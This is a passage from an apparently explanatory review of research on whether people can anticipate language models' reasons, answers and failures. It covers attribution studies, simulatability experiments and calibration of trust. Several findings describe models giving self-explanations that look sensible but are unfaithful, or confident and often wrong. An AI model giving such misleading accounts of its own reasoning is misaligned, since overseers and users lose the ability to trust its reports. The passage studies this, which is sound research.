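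Prasad and colleagues turned these explanations into word scores in three ways. The simplest gave a score of 1 to every input word that also appeared in the explanation, except common words such as "the". For the second, they trained extra models to read the explanation along with the input, and used integrated gradients to find which input words those models relied on. For the third, three of the researchers read 60 examples and marked the words they believed the worker had in mind, and each word's score was the share of the three who marked it.

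They then used integrated gradients to score the same words for eight models. Six were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. These were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and each large version had roughly three times as many parameters as its base version. The other two were a recurrent network, which processes words in order, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores order.

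A raw correlation between the two sets of scores can mislead. A model that always gives high scores to words in certain positions might match people's expectations by accident. Prasad and colleagues therefore also calculated each correlation with an explanation written for some other, randomly chosen example, and subtracted it:

$$\Delta = \tanh\Big(\text{average of }\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(r) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_{\text{random}})\big]\Big).$$

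The arctanh function stretches correlations onto a scale where averaging them works better, and tanh converts the result back. A score of zero means the real explanation matched the model no better than a random explanation did.

The table shows results for the 60 examples the researchers marked by hand, and each model's accuracy on the wider dataset, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Model family | Agreement, base | Agreement, large | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, large |
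|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.39 | 0.27 | 48% | 49% |
| RoBERTa | 0.31 | 0.21 | 50% | 55% |
| ELECTRA | 0.33 | 0.20 | 52% | 58% |

The base models average 0.34 and the large ones 0.23. The automatic scoring methods gave lower numbers, but the base models still scored higher. Scoring by shared words gave 0.16 for the base models and 0.09 for the large ones, and scoring with the specially trained models gave 0.09 and −0.01. All three differences were statistically significant.

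This is good evidence that agreement fell with size within these three families, but it doesn't show that simpler models are always easier to understand. Agreement was 0.29 for the recurrent network and 0.04 for the bag-of-words model, both below BERT-base. It also doesn't show that higher accuracy caused the fall. BERT-large was barely more accurate than BERT-base, yet its agreement was 0.12 lower. Without the bag-of-words model, which did badly on everything, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was −0.04.

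The study also covered only mistakes, because workers wrote explanations only when they had fooled a model. All eight models got the 60 hand-marked examples wrong. Using the same mistakes makes the comparison between models fair, but it leaves out the examples the transformers got right, about half the dataset, where their reasons may have been more ordinary.

A bigger limitation is that the workers were writing about models other than these eight. They were trying to fool another BERT-large model and later a set of RoBERTa models, trained on different data. Prasad and colleagues assumed that people's expectations would carry over. The study therefore measures whether a model relies on the words that people consider important in a problem, not whether people who know a particular model can identify its reasons. The link from explanations to word scores was also loose, since the hand-marked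 scores correlated only 0.24 with the shared-word scores and 0.14 with those from the specially trained models.

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, did not limit their comparison to mistakes. They had 744 people classify customer reviews, film reviews or common-sense questions and highlight the words that justified their answers. They then compared the highlights with the words that two other attribution methods rated as important for 16 transformers. One method follows the network's attention from layer to layer, and the other passes the output score backwards through the network to the words. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, agreement fell as model size increased in five of the six combinations of dataset and method, significantly in four. It rose significantly in the sixth.

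People also differed from each other in what they highlighted, even when they had chosen the same answer. Their highlights varied with age and ethnicity, and the models tended to match those of older and white participants best. A model can therefore decide for reasons that one group expects and another does not.

A later study, *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024), detected no clear trend in either direction. It applied LIME to four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a Microsoft transformer, with 22 million to 304 million parameters. On common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 33% to 38% with size, while overlap with people's highlights stayed at about 0.23. On sentence pairs like the one about the children, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.2% and overlap went from 0.28 to 0.26, a difference within the margin of error. Each overlap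 figure comes from only 100 examples, and an accuracy gain of one percentage point is too small to expect much change in overlap.

Heyen and colleagues also deleted the words that LIME picked out and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. It fell most for the largest model on every dataset, which suggests that LIME was finding words that influenced that model's answers. But those words were no more likely to match the ones people had highlighted than the words LIME picked out for smaller models.

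### Image classifiers

The largest comparisons use image classifiers. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely 84 classifiers agreed with maps of the parts of an image that people consider important. The maps came from two earlier games in which a player revealed parts of a picture to help a partner recognise the object. DenseNet121 agreed most with the maps, at 38% of the level that people reach with each other. The most accurate classifier, which was right 85.8% of the time, reached only 22%, about the same as one that was right 63% of the time.

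*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that as image classifiers become more accurate, they at first rely more on the parts of an image that people use. Beyond a certain accuracy, their agreement with people drops steeply as they start to exploit backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

Two details weaken the case for a decline. About half of Fel and colleagues' classifiers did no better than a single average map, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture, so the comparison partly measures how much each classifier favours the centre. Fel and colleagues also scored the classifiers with plain gradients, which measure only the effect of tiny changes to the finished image. As in the example of the output that levels off, the gradient can be zero for a feature that mattered a great deal. If the outputs of more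 accurate classifiers level off more often, some of the decline could come from the method.

The decline is avoidable. When Fel and colleagues trained classifiers to match the human maps as well as name the objects, the classifiers became more accurate and agreed more closely with the maps.

### Larger models that edit their own inputs

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence in the other direction. It covers ten instruction-tuned models, four from the Llama 3 family (1 billion to 70 billion parameters) and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (1.5 billion to 72 billion). Each model classified a text, rewrote it with as few changes as possible to try to change its own answer, and then classified the new version. If the answer changed, the edits must have affected something the model relies on.

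The texts were film reviews and sentence pairs from *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets in which people have highlighted the evidence for each answer. Kalyvas and colleagues measured agreement as the share of a model's changes that fell on highlighted words:

$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{\text{changes to highlighted words}}{\text{all changes}}.$$

ESMP, or "evidence-supported modification precision", is the share of a model's word changes that fall on words people highlighted. Suppose people highlighted "dull", "predictable" and "failed" in a sentence from the study's prompts, "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience". A model that replaces those three words with "lively", "surprising" and "managed", and also changes "audience" to "critics", scores 0.75 because three of its four changes are on highlighted words. A model that changes only "dull" scores a perfect 1,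 because highlighted words that the model leaves alone don't affect the score.

Both measures rose with model size. The rank correlation with size was 0.87 for how often a model flipped its own answer and 0.78 for ESMP. On film reviews, the smallest Llama flipped its answer 4% of the time and the largest 89%, while ESMP rose from 0.33 to 0.50. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the flip rate rose from 12% to 87% and ESMP from 0.30 to 0.59.

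But some of this improvement is probably in editing skill. When a model's edits flip its answer only 4% of the time, they tell us almost nothing about what its answers depend on. The model might decide for ordinary reasons and just be bad at rewriting. On sentence pairs, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model could already flip 84% of its answers. The model ten times its size flipped 94%, but ESMP rose only from 0.48 to 0.50.

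The rise in ESMP on film reviews is harder to dismiss. It went from 0.40 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.50 for the 70-billion-parameter one, although both flipped about 90% of their answers. But the larger model also left more of each review unchanged, and making fewer stray changes raises the score by itself. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't calculate how random changes would score, so it's hard to tell how good 0.50 is. Even the largest models made between 40% and 50% of their changes outside the highlighted words.

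### Agreement can be superficial

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the words behind its answer before changing any of them. This produced the highest ESMP in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Compared with simply asking for an edit, it raised ESMP and lowered the flip rate on both datasets for the three largest Qwen models. The biggest change was for the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, where ESMP rose from 0.43 to 0.60 and the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%.

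So the prompt led these models to pick words that looked more reasonable to people but had less influence on the answer. Someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they seemed would have preferred the less faithful ones. But across all ten models, the flip rate averaged 63% with this prompt and 62% with the plain one, so the prompt didn't make explanations less faithful in general.

### Why the results disagree

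Even for a single model, the method used to identify important words can determine whether agreement with people rises or falls. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on sentence pairs, which made it much more accurate, and measured its agreement with people's highlights before and after. Agreement rose from 45% to 49% when they identified the important words with a gradient-based attribution method, but fell from 43% to 30% when they asked the model to list them. The training had evidently made the model rely on more human-like evidence but made it worse at naming that evidence. Attribution gave the more favourable trend here, so the disagreement between Prasad and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues can't be explained by attribution methods always making better models look less human-like.

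The result also depends on how agreement is defined. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes two tests that use people's highlights directly. The first gives a model only the highlighted words and checks whether its answer stays the same. On five of six datasets, RoBERTa matched people less well by this test than much simpler classifiers did. The second removes the highlighted words and checks whether the model's confidence drops, and here the stronger models did better. Both results make sense if a stronger model uses the words people highlight and also a lot of the surrounding text. People would then be right that the highlighted words affect the model's answer, but would underestimate how much of the other text does too.

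The models also differ in size and training. The largest DeBERTaV3 has less than a third of the parameters of the smallest Llama that Kalyvas and colleagues tested, so agreement could fall with size among the smaller models and rise among the larger ones. The smaller transformers also learned each task from thousands of labelled examples, which often contain accidental patterns like the word "Posting". An instruction-tuned model can do the task without that training, so it has less chance to pick up a dataset's quirks. Heyen and colleagues suspected that post-training on human feedback might significantly change their results. Nobody appears to have tested this by applying one attribution method to both kinds of model across a wide range of sizes.

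*Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) fits the more favourable view. People's judgments of which words in a prompt matter matched the results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini well and those for Llama 2 less well. But these models come from different companies and differ in much more than capability.

Larger models may describe their reasons more faithfully. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied 75 models from 13 families in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* and found that larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations on every measure. Mayne and colleagues found the same trend across six sizes of Qwen 3 but no clear trend among commercial models, and they suggest that the link with size no longer holds above a modest level of capability. Faithful explanations would help people learn a model's reasons after the fact, even if they had expected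 different ones.

### Expectations about newer models

Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had people and language models, including frontier ones, judge 500 moral cases and state their reasons. The models' verdicts often matched those of most people, but their stated reasons gave different weight to considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises, even when the verdicts were the same. A person who takes a shared verdict as a sign of shared reasons will therefore often misjudge how the model would explain itself. Because the study compared stated reasons, it can't establish what produced the verdicts.

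Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people's expectations more directly. They used two models that write out their reasoning before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. For each sentence of the reasoning, they deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and had the model write the sentence again after each deletion. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. The models always chose their most probable next word, so chance couldn't cause the change.

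Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions. Each question showed a piece of reasoning about a simple arithmetic problem and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even when at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

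In one problem, the model had to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters", depended on the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though an obvious guess would be the earlier sentence that restated the problem. Without that remark, the model began working out what to find first.

This result is less alarming than the score suggests. Deleting the remark changed the model's next sentence, but the model may well have reached the same total in a different way. People might do much better at picking the sentences that affect the final answer. Both models also solved every problem in the test, so the experiment can't show whether a weaker model's reasoning would have been easier to follow.

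## How well people predict a model's answers

People can misjudge a model's reasons and still predict its answers, as they could have done with the program that sorted posts about religion. In experiments that compare weaker and stronger language models, observers have predicted the stronger models' answers at least roughly as well as the weaker models'. But most of these observers were language models too, and the human observers predicted answers only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

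### The two-round experiment

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. An observer sees the question and the answer, but not the explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a related question.
3. The observer reads the explanation and predicts again.
4. The researchers put the related question to the model and score both predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the two predictions as

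$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x'),$$

where $P$ is the observer, $x$ the original question, $y$ the model's answer to it, $e$ the explanation and $x'$ the related question. The *simulatability gain* is the observer's accuracy in the second round minus their accuracy in the first.

First-round accuracy is the most direct evidence of whether capable models are harder to predict, because it measures how well someone who has seen one of a model's answers can guess the next. The gain measures how much the model's explanations add to that accuracy. A model could easily score high on one and low on the other.

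Hase and Bansal developed this design in 2020 because some earlier studies showed people an explanation of the answer they had to predict. A LIME explanation includes an estimate of the model's output, so it nearly reveals the answer. In their forward simulation test, people studied sixteen examples of a model's behaviour and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same sixteen examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, people predicted the model's output for an edited input, before and after reading an explanation of its output for the original input.

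Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the answers of small neural networks. The networks judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, or whether a person in a census record earned more than $50,000. Before seeing explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records, compared with 50% for guessing.

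Explanations rarely helped people predict a model's answers. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds and reported twenty comparisons, of which two were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy on census records by 11 points, and showing people a similar known example raised accuracy on edited inputs by almost 10 points.

In one case, the film-review model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It rated an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. One explanation gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason for the first rating, which gave people no information about a sentence without that word. After reading the explanations, people predicted correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts.

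Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but there was no evidence that they predicted better after reading explanations they had rated highly.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could rely on language models' explanations of their own answers. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each take several facts to answer. For each answer and explanation from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, language models wrote ten related questions. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each related question.

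In the Casablanca example, GPT-4's answer about pork belly contradicted its explanation, so this pair counts as a miss. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer. For example, the statement that omnivores can eat meat doesn't imply whether the model would say pigs can use chopsticks. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer.

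In a second task, the models picked which of two replies to an online post people had preferred, and GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers. The table shows precision for explanations the models wrote before answering and for those they wrote after.

| Model | StrategyQA, before | StrategyQA, after | Preferred replies, before | Preferred replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% | 86.3% | 85.2% |
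| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

On StrategyQA, where people made the judgments, GPT-4 matched their expectations about 5.5 points more often than GPT-3.5 did. This is the most direct human evidence on capability, and it suggests that people predict the stronger model better, but it is weak. Chen and colleagues caution that the two models may differ in many ways besides scale. The study also had no round without explanations, and the workers used their own knowledge to fill gaps in what a model had written. By the agreement formula given earlier, someone who ignored the explanations and got 80% of the questions right would match GPT-4 5.5 points more often if GPT-4 were about nine points more accurate than GPT-3.5. On the preference task, GPT-4 may have found its own judgments easier to predict.

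A precision of about 80% means that a person who trusts these explanations will wrongly predict the model's answer to about one related question in five. People can't spot the bad explanations by how convincing they are. Workers rated each explanation for factual correctness and coherence, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Different workers' ratings of the same explanation correlated at 0.39, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain this result. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models more predictable.

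The measure can detect explanations that are bad enough. When the researchers made models defend the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

### People predicting GPT-4

Hong and Roth added the missing first round. Their 28 volunteers, all students and mostly frequent users of language models, worked with 50 StrategyQA questions that GPT-4 had answered and explained. Each question came with seven altered versions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote one each, and the other four followed fixed rules, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds" or adding an "if" clause that changed the premise. For example, one question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. One altered version specified that the Oscars had been modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

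| How the question changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or weaker quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Changed premise | 36% | 40% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

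After people saw the explanations, their accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about fifteen more correct predictions out of 700. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and people may also do slightly better on a second attempt even without explanations. Their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

How a question was altered affected people's accuracy far more than the explanation did. People did worse than a coin toss when the premise changed, but were right about 80% of the time when only a quantifier changed. This is partly because models change their answers more often after some alterations than others. In the full set of questions, the answer changed for over half of the questions with altered premises but only 35% of those with added facts. A comparison of how well people predict two AI models could therefore easily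 favor either model if the questions for one were altered more drastically than those for the other.

The participants' written reasons show how explanations can help or mislead. One person used GPT-4's remark about a free school lunch programme to correctly predict its answer to a follow-up question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another predicted correctly at first, then changed their mind because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. They wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

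Hong and Roth repeated the experiment with two language models as predictors. Explanations raised the weaker model's score (GPT-3.5 Turbo) by about 31 points on average and the stronger model's (GPT-4.1) by about 15. The stronger model had less room to improve because it did better in the first round.

These gains look much larger than the human one mainly because of the scoring. The model predictors could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. For example, when GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 48% to 81%. But the share of questions it guessed on rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 84% to 88%.

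The predictors also guessed GPT-3.5's answers, so the same data allow another comparison of a weaker and a stronger model. On first-round questions where it made a guess, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly predicted GPT-3.5's answer 72% of the time and GPT-4's 83% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 70% and 84%. (These are averages over the seven kinds of question, for models that answered first and explained afterwards.) Accuracy could explain the difference, if both predictors mostly worked out the right answer and GPT-4 was right more often than GPT-3.5. Resemblance between predictor and model can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4 better than it predicted GPT-3.5, which is from its own family.

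### Eighteen models

Mayne and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing 18 models, including the leading commercial ones from the end of 2025. All the predictors were language models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and three smaller open ones.

The questions came from seven datasets. Six contained yes/no questions about a person described in a record, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained driving dilemmas like the one in which GPT-5.2 spared the women. Mayne and colleagues paired each record with another real one that differed in at most two features, which gave 7,000 pairs. Using real records avoided the implausible people that artificial edits can create, such as an executive on an entry-level salary.

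A predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, so they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracies without and with the explanation, and NSG stands for *normalized simulatability gain*. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so explanations remove 30% of the errors. The same six-point rise from 0.40 gives an NSG of only 0.10. A negative NSG means explanations make predictions worse.

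| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
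| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

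Without explanations, the smallest models were the hardest to predict. Prediction accuracy rose by several points as the Qwen and Gemma models grew to a few billion parameters, then levelled off. For the commercial models, accuracy was always between 69% and 75%, in no consistent order. Anthropic's largest model was the most predictable of its three, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro was less predictable than Gemini 3 Flash. There is no sign here that the most capable models had become harder to predict.

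Better accuracy explains little of the rise, unlike in the comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tasks were hard even for the large models. On the six datasets with correct answers, the smallest Qwen was right 49% of the time and the largest 55%. Under the agreement formula, that six-point gain would raise agreement by only about one point for a predictor that gets 60% of such questions right. But the predictors did 5.5 points better on the largest Qwen than on the smallest.

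There are two other reasons for doubt. First, four of the five predictors are themselves among the 18 models, so larger models may have looked more predictable because they judge cases as the predictors do. Second, the smallest Qwen gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset. Anyone who had used it for ten minutes would notice this and could then predict it nearly perfectly, but it came out as one of the hardest models to predict because the predictors saw only one of its answers at a time. With equal practice on every model, the trend among the small models might well reverse.

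Variation between runs accounted for a minority of the errors, so most were avoidable in principle. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find how accurate a predictor would be if it always knew the model's most common answer. Their figures imply a maximum accuracy of about 94% for the largest Qwen and 97% for the largest Gemma, compared with about 81% for the actual predictors when given explanations.

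### What explanations add as models grow

Explanations reduced the predictors' errors for all 18 models, by between 11% and 37%. The reduction grew with model size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. It also grew in the Gemma family, but only between 1 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Earlier studies of whether explanations reflect a model's real reasons also differ on the effect of scale. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better, but Mayne and colleagues cite two other studies with different results. Parcalabescu and Frank's *On measuring faithfulness or self-consistency of natural language explanations* (2024) found mixed results, and Matton and colleagues' *Walk the talk?* (2025) found that larger models did worse. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different methods. Siegel and colleagues inserted single words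 into the questions, Parcalabescu and Frank compared which parts of the input influenced the answer and the explanation, and Matton and colleagues altered whole concepts.

Post-training may matter more than size. Mayne and colleagues tested published versions of the Olmo 3 models from successive stages of training. NSG was flat or fell during the initial text-prediction stages. It generally rose during post-training, although one round of instruction tuning lowered it, and reached 34% for the final 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Giving commercial models more time to reason had little effect. In the Qwen models, the raw reasoning helped predictors less than the explanation written for the user, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long.

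NSG varied widely by subject. Averaged over all the models, it was 43% for diabetes diagnoses and 6% for driving dilemmas. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, it was −30% on the dilemmas, so predictors would have done better to ignore what the model wrote.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen and 13% for the smallest Gemma, but in 6% to 9% for the commercial models. The term is a little too strong, because some predictors may have been wrong before reading the explanation.

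The gains also depend little on the model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell only from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family, and by two to three points for the other families. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from reading any competent argument for the answer. Explanations helped partly because predictors expected models to change their answers too often. When a model had kept its answer, predictors wrongly expected a switch in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one.

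Records with a few listed features are also easier to explain than most of what people ask models to do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user requests. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function that picks a random number. It misstated the range of numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. The predictor had to read the original exchange and judge whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

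Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to explain such behaviour in themselves. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Whether models can stand in for people

Researchers use language models as predictors because they are cheap. The best evidence for using them comes from Chen and colleagues, who measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On StrategyQA, kappa was 0.504 between pairs of people, 0.486 between people and GPT-4, and 0.339 between people and the weaker GPT-3.5. On the preference task, people agreed slightly more with GPT-4 (0.296) than with each other (0.265), though both figures are low.

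But these people were judging what an explanation implied, which is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a model. When Hong and Roth's participants had to predict GPT-4's answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as they did on 60% of questions in the first round and 59% in the second. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, was no better as a substitute for people, matching them on 57% in both rounds. If yes and no are about equally common, chance agreement is 50%, so 60% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2.

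In the experiments by Poché and colleagues, where predictors tended to solve the task themselves instead of simulating the classifier, three models from different companies made the same prediction about 85% of the time. Using several models as predictors is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, because they may share the same shortcuts. One classifier in that study sorted short biographies by profession. A model predicting its output scored 0.71 whether the explanation of "dentist" listed words about teeth and dentistry or words about professors and scholarship. A person would probably have noticed the difference between the two lists.

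The choice of predictor affects the results as much as the choice of model does. In Mayne and colleagues' study, first-round accuracy ranged from 65% for the weakest predictor to 79% for the strongest, a wider spread than across the 18 models. The two strongest predictors gained about five points from explanations, and the other three gained about eleven. Hong and Roth's participants started at 61% but gained only two points, so people may not benefit from explanations as much as the weaker predictors did.

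The trend across models may not hold for people, because there is no good reason to expect them to be worse than model predictors by the same amount for every model. A newer language model may share much of its training data and habits of judgment with the models predicting it, but not with people. People could therefore be getting worse, or better, at predicting commercial models even though the results from model predictors are flat. Mayne and colleagues have published their question pairs, so researchers could test this by giving a few hundred of them to people.

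## How well people predict where a model will succeed or fail

People decide which tasks to give a language model by guessing which ones it will get right, so its usefulness to them depends on how good those guesses are as well as on its accuracy. If they give it only tasks it can do, its failures on other tasks hardly matter.

People's sense of difficulty helps them predict where a language model will fail, because models fail more often on questions that people find hard. It helps much less with predicting the mistakes that models still make on easy questions. Stronger models make fewer of those mistakes, but the newest tests measure only the errors, not people's forecasts of them, so they can't show whether people now predict them better or worse.

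### Generalizing from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people extend what they have seen a model do to what they haven't. Each respondent read a question $x$ and estimated the probability $b(x)$ that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered another question, $x'$, and could revise their estimate to $b(x \mid x')$. The researchers recorded the change:

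$$\Delta = b(x \mid x') - b(x).$$

They collected 18,972 of these judgments. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles chosen because language models did poorly on them.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small transformer, to predict which pairs would and showed respondents more of those. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, did so 64% of the time. BERT's result suggests that people's inferences about models are regular enough for a small model to learn.

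BERT predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. It also predicted that someone who saw a model fail a chemistry question would probably revise their view of how it would do on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom wouldn't affect their view of its arithmetic. Failing a basic question about colours would lower people's expectations of the model in chemistry, while a correct answer would barely change them.

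These would be reasonable inferences about a student, but they were wrong about Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. It calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also solved a puzzle about football players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, respondents who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

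### When mistakes are costly

A belief becomes a decision once the person weighs up what a mistake would cost. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs $\alpha$. Someone who thinks the model will be right with probability $b$ expects to gain $b - \alpha(1-b)$ by using it, so they should use it when

$$b \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as large, the threshold is 99%.

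People can do worse with a better model when the threshold is high. Suppose a person has 300 questions, 100 of each of three kinds, and has watched a small model fail a physics problem and a large model solve one. The large model can answer every question that the small one can.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sums: actual accuracy (person's belief) | 98% (95%) | 99% (99%) |
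| School physics | 40% (40%) | 80% (96%) |
| University physics | 5% (10%) | 60% (92%) |
| Net gain if a mistake costs 1 | +96 | +178 |
| Net gain if a mistake costs 9 | +80 | −310 |

The person trusts the small model only with sums, whichever threshold applies. They trust the large model with everything, which gives 239 right answers and 61 wrong ones. That result is good if mistakes do little harm, but terrible if they do a lot. The terrible result comes from the person's inaccurate beliefs about the large model. Someone with accurate beliefs and a 90% threshold would have used it only for sums and gained 90, more than they could have gained with the small model.

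Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. For each question, they gave a score of $b$ if the model was right and $\alpha(1-b)$ if it was wrong, and rescaled the total so that perfect foresight would score 1. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
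| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and lowest at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. GPT-4's 0.379 means people would have given it about a 62% chance of answering correctly on the questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. That difference is very small for a sample of 500 question pairs. The rescaling also removes any credit for failing less often, so the table doesn't show that people would lose more by relying on GPT-4 than on Alpaca.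 GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold also deserves less weight, because a more accurate model scores higher whenever people are generally optimistic.

Survey respondents rated unnamed, hypothetical models rather than GPT-4 itself, and the beliefs used in the comparison came from BERT. Real users know which model they have chosen, have usually seen far more than one answer, and may initially trust a famous model either more or less than an unnamed one.

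### Easy questions are safer but not safe

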